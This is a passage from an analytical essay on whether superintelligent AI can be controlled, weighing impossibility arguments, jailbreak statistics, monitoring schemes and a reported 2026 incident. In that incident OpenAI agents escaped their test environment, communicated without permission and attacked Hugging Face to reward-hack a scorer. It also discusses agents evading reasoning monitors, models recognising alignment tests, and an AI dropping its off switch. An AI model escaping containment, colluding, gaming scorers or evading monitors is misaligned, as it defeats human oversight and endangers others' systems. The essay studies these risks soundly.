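Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to inputs designed to trick a model. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which a model should refuse to produce. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to build safety measures into the model and sometimes into its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor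 had already said that aligning models was not useless, so this dispute is partly about emphasis.

In the phishing example, a human attacker has a familiar aim, and the attack has to pass through systems that defenders run. A superintelligence with plans of its own might find a route that nobody was watching. The 2024 essay doesn't deal with that case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI behind it. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still transform society. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They object to both hopeful and fearful visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species", as Yampolskiy does when he compares testing a model to studying a new animal from an island.

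They therefore disagree with him mostly about how AI will develop. They don't expect to need a method for controlling a hostile superintelligence in the foreseeable future, so they don't offer one. If they are wrong, email scanners would do little to control such a system.

Critics have attacked the forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered another critic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* He had agreed with them about the economy so far, but argued that AI's emergent capabilities make its risks different in kind and justify limits on what companies may release. His premise is close to Yampolskiy's argument from unexpected capabilities.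 Narayanan and Kapoor describe the drawbacks of such limits and recommend making society more resilient to attacks instead. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to fund this, which is a practical weakness in their position because defences outside the model protect people only if someone builds them.

### Accepting the limits and managing the risk

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* is the philosophical paper closest to Yampolskiy's reasoning, but it ends by recommending something he considers inadequate. It repeatedly cites Yampolskiy's 2022 paper and reuses his paradox of the order to disobey. Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and making sure it meets safety requirements in every possible situation, and argues that this is unattainable for a superintelligence. Haider argues from logic, ethics and the theory of computation,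 and does not use the failures of language models as evidence.

One of Haider's arguments comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that no general test for harmful programs can exist. They start by assuming a checker that can determine, for any program, whether it would ever harm humans. If someone adds an instruction to harm humans at the end of any harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original one finishes running. The checker could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist. As with Rice's theorem, developers could still prove that a particular, simpler program is safe.

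Another argument concerns an AI that takes only actions it can prove to be good and is deciding whether to build a more capable successor. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on the successor's proofs. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable, let alone those of a stronger system. The AI could therefore have good evidence that its successor is safe, but no guarantee. The same limit applies to the chain of generations that Belrose and Pope describe.

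Haider also discusses an attempt by Soares and colleagues to design an AI that doesn't mind being switched off. Such an AI has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to protect the off switch. It might leave the switch out of its next version if keeping it took even slight effort.

Haider concludes from this that developers should give up on complete control and manage the risk by accepting a small rate of error, monitoring running systems, keeping people involved in decisions, and putting resources into catching deviations early. This is a serious version of the reply that everyone knows software isn't safe. The theorems, like Yampolskiy's calculation about a billion decisions a second, rule out certainty without showing how large the remaining risk is. But Haider gives no reason to think that the risk from a superintelligence would be small enough to manage.

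The size of the risk depends partly on whether humans or AI systems do the monitoring. Some of the obstacles Yampolskiy describes are human limits, such as slow reactions and difficulty taking in large amounts of information, which AI monitors would remove or reduce. Other obstacles would remain, including hidden backdoors and systems that behave well until they are strong enough not to. A fast monitor might still notice the bad behaviour when it began and contain it.

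Several monitors could do better than one. If each of ten monitors missed half of all escape attempts, and their mistakes were independent, all ten would miss only about one attempt in 1,000. If they all missed the same attempts, ten would be no better than one. Yampolskiy gave Hagens a reason to worry about such shared failures when he discussed the OpenAI agents' escape that summer. He said thousands of agents had worked together for four months without reporting one another to humans, and he pointed out that they were copies of the same model, so each could regard the others as itself. That is a good reason not to use copies of a model to monitor it, but much weaker evidence against monitors that different developers have built in different ways.

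### Arvan on tests and policing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, reached a conclusion much like Yampolskiy's through a separate argument. His Scientific American essay, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, begins with the same kind of evidence, including Bing Chat's threats and a message in which Google's Gemini told a user to die, but doesn't mention Yampolskiy.

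Arvan argues that no test can establish that a language model is aligned. He supposes that a model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Every observation before then fits both rules equally well. That date has now passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. He says some harmful rule will always fit all of researchers' results, because a model can meet endlessly many situations and they can test only a few.

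This is logically correct, but it applies to almost everything. The evidence that a bridge is sound also fits the hypothesis that it will collapse next week, and engineers reasonably ignore that hypothesis because they know of nothing that would cause it. Two rules can fit the data equally well without being equally likely, so the important question is which rules training tends to produce. Researchers disagree about that. Marks, for instance, did not think training was understood well enough to rule out a model that behaves well only while developers are testing it.

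Arvan also claims that a misaligned model would probably hide its aims just long enough to cause harm. His own examples are evidence of unreliable training but hardly of concealment, since Bing Chat and Gemini openly threatened ordinary users.

Arvan differs from Yampolskiy most over the remedy. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Arvan thinks people can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI the way they get it from one another, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Yampolskiy accepts the comparison up to a point. He told Hagens that humanity has never created a safe human either, and that employees steal and spouses cheat despite morals and lie detectors. People cope because they are about equally powerful, so a group can restrain an individual. He expects that to stop working against something a million times smarter.

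Deterrence also works only on those who expect to be caught and care about the penalty. The AI in Arvan's example waits until it has power over humanity before it lies, and by then the police could no longer threaten it.

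## Where the readings part and what the evidence shows

Yampolskiy and most of his critics accept that users can jailbreak today's models and that developers don't fully understand them. They disagree about how reliable control has to be, whether developers can foresee what a model will be able to do, and whether a chatbot's failures are evidence about a superintelligence.

### Perfect control or a low failure rate

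Yampolskiy bases his demand for perfection on general limits of proof and computation. Other researchers have looked for limits specific to language models. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) present two theorems in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they describe as work in progress. The first is that for some models no classifier can detect jailbreaks with arbitrarily good accuracy. They suppose that the most powerful model anyone can still jailbreak has such a classifier. Its developers could then make it reply safely whenever the classifier detected a jailbreak. This would produce a better-aligned and therefore more powerful model, which contradicts the starting assumption.

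The proof has a gap. If the classifier were perfect, nobody could jailbreak the improved model, so it wouldn't belong to the group in which the original was the most powerful, and there would be no contradiction.

The second theorem resembles Yampolskiy's argument that a machine overseer would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it oversees. According to the theorem, a weaker model can never detect every jailbreak of a model that is at least as good at everything and better at something. Rao and colleagues tested this by having three models of different ability judge the results of three jailbreak attempts on each model. GPT-4o, the strongest, was right every time about the two weaker models but only once in three about itself. The weakest was never right. Nine judgements per model are too few to establish a pattern. The theorem is also compatible with a monitor that catches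 99% of jailbreaks, and it doesn't cover a small monitor that is better than the large model at the one task of spotting dangerous requests.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a model's answer as the result of an auction in which internal components with partial knowledge compete to shape it. An ideal answer would report that knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supply, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when the components compete over a fact they all hold.

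Without that competition, the conflict disappears. A second version of the theorem requires components to disagree about the probability of the word that actually comes next. A third needs no disagreement, but it depends on how one divides the model into parts and counts their contributions. Each version shows that the model ends up more confident than its parts justify, but none proves that its answer must be false.

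Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about trade talks between two countries but not about their outcome. It could invent an agreement, or it could answer that the talks took place but that it has no information on how they ended. The second answer is truthful, and its only drawback is that it is less satisfying, which matters little to anyone concerned with control.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, also finds that the first stage of training produces some errors, for statistical reasons. It argues that they persist partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. If a model lost three points for a wrong answer and gained one for a right answer, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's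 o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 24% to 22%.

Developers have also reduced jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that screening a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of a large set of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants still got through all eight stages. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had jailbroken every system they tested, though finding a general jailbreak for biological misuse took them ten minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

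Even if few attacks succeed, a persistent attacker may still get through. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one may block others like it, and a company can suspend an account after the first few. The acceptable rate therefore depends on how much harm one failure does and whether anyone can respond in time. For a wrong date or a rude reply, today's rates may be tolerable. Yampolskiy's standard for a superintelligence depends on his claim that there would be no chance to recover from the first serious failure, which none of these theorems addresses.

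### Predicting averages and predicting abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring had produced many of the jumps. If a task requires ten correct steps, for example, a model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95% will see its success on the whole task rise from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Anyone who measured the separate steps could have anticipated the ability, provided they had thought to test for that task.

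Developers have had more success predicting pretraining loss, a general measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that November, and METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed them two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, a year's progress used to raise the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text by about 2%, and now raises it by about 17%.

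Scaling laws relate loss to computing power and data, so a break in the trend over time doesn't show that they failed, even though they would ordinarily suggest a slowdown. OpenAI's staff knew what they were training and may have expected the drop. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test data is small.

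Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

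Broader measures don't always agree with one another either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Progress on the fourth, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, kept to a straight line. METR's researchers have offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two indexes of capability did not. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

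None of these measures identifies a particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This supports the narrower claim in Yampolskiy's monitorability paper that developers will miss some abilities. It is also consistent with his concession there that general trends are predictable.

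Pachocki proposes a way to use the general trend without predicting each ability. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't pass a limit until they could understand and monitor models well enough to meet a set milestone. Forecasters would have to predict much less than Yampolskiy's complete list of abilities. The plan could still fail if a dangerous ability appeared below the limit, and the difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how far capability can rise while loss stays the same. Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

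### How much a failure should change the odds

Suppose someone gives even odds to whether controlling a superintelligence is possible. If it is impossible, guardrails on today's models will very probably fail, say with 95% probability. If it is possible, they will still probably fail, because the methods are new and companies are in a hurry, so say 90%. These figures are only illustrative. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence, yields:

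*P*(impossible | failures) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The failures raise the probability from 50% to about 51%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 63%, but jailbreaks of similar models have similar causes, so ten of them would raise it much less.

On the same figures, success would be stronger evidence than failure. Guardrails had a 5% chance of holding if control is impossible and a 10% chance if it is possible, so if they had held, the probability that control is impossible would have fallen to 33%. Yampolskiy has conceded that developers may do well with the next few models. If he means that early success is equally likely whether or not control is possible, then the same must be true of early failure, because the two chances add up to 100% in each case. Neither result would then change the odds. He can therefore count jailbreaks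 as support only if he also counts good guardrails as evidence against his view, at least a little.

Failures are better evidence of whether companies are likely to find adequate methods in time. Suppose guardrails would keep failing with 90% probability if companies were off course to find them, but with only 30% probability if they were on course. The same record of failures would then raise the probability that companies are off course from 50% to 75%. That is a serious warning, but it concerns a race between safety research and capability, which more money or a slower pace could affect.

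### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Unlike a jailbreak, this was a case of AI agents breaking out of confinement without a human attacker directing them.

On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy described the attack on Hugging Face as "four months of thousands of agents working together". METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they found about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, 700 of which joined the attack. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so the total over a longer period could be higher. Axios' *AI's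 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also refers to thousands of agents.

The four months are harder to support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May and the alert that led to the agents' discovery to 19 July, just under ten weeks later. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days. Yampolskiy is right that OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise its significance.

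His account also omits that the tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not given the agents the protections it uses for customers, and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running. The company later found that the set-up it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

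These findings suggest that known safeguards would have helped a great deal, but the safeguards have limits. OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so they might do worse against something unfamiliar. The monitors also work best when a model can't choose what its written reasoning reveals. According to METR's *Notes*, a small amount of extra training raised four models' average score for controlling their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks, which is still low. And if safeguards cut the share of agents that attacked a hundredfold, from one in ten to one in a thousand, a company running several thousand agents could still expect a few attacks.

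The agents had a narrower aim than Yampolskiy's talk of a breakout might suggest. Forlini reports that they had already found a way to produce answers to the test without properly solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and it resembles Barten and Yampolskiy's vaccine story.

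Yampolskiy stressed that the agents were copies of one model, but they didn't all behave alike. Some refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", and others argued over tactics. The refusals didn't stop the attack, which a security alert finally exposed.

The escape fits Yampolskiy's 2012 prediction, which he described to Hagens as "spot on", but it also fits the more modest view that poorly monitored systems sometimes escape. With so many safeguards missing, an escape was fairly likely whether or not AI can be controlled, so the incident is only weak evidence that control is impossible.

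It more strongly supports another point he made in the same interview. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, he said, but a system can now be dangerous during the test itself. This happened in July. One of the independent investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Yampolskiy told Hagens about other encouraging signs, including that perhaps 1,200 workers at leading AI companies had asked the government to make a slowdown possible. These reactions count against his earlier prediction that small accidents would mostly get people used to AI failures. By late August, however, OpenAI had begun to resume some of its research.

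### Whether models fail every test

Yampolskiy also told Hagens that "every single report says that the model failed all the tests" and that companies release the models anyway. The first claim is false if taken literally, because METR found in August 2025 that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. Many safety tests also produce a rate rather than a pass or a fail, and the rate can depend heavily on the set-up, as OpenAI's hundredfold difference shows. He is partly right about releases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the July attack, is publicly available, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack and locked it away afterwards.

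A better reason for concern is that models may pass alignment tests because they recognize that they are being tested. In November 2026 METR published a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Passing an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be, which supports Yampolskiy's argument about selection better than his claim that models fail everything.
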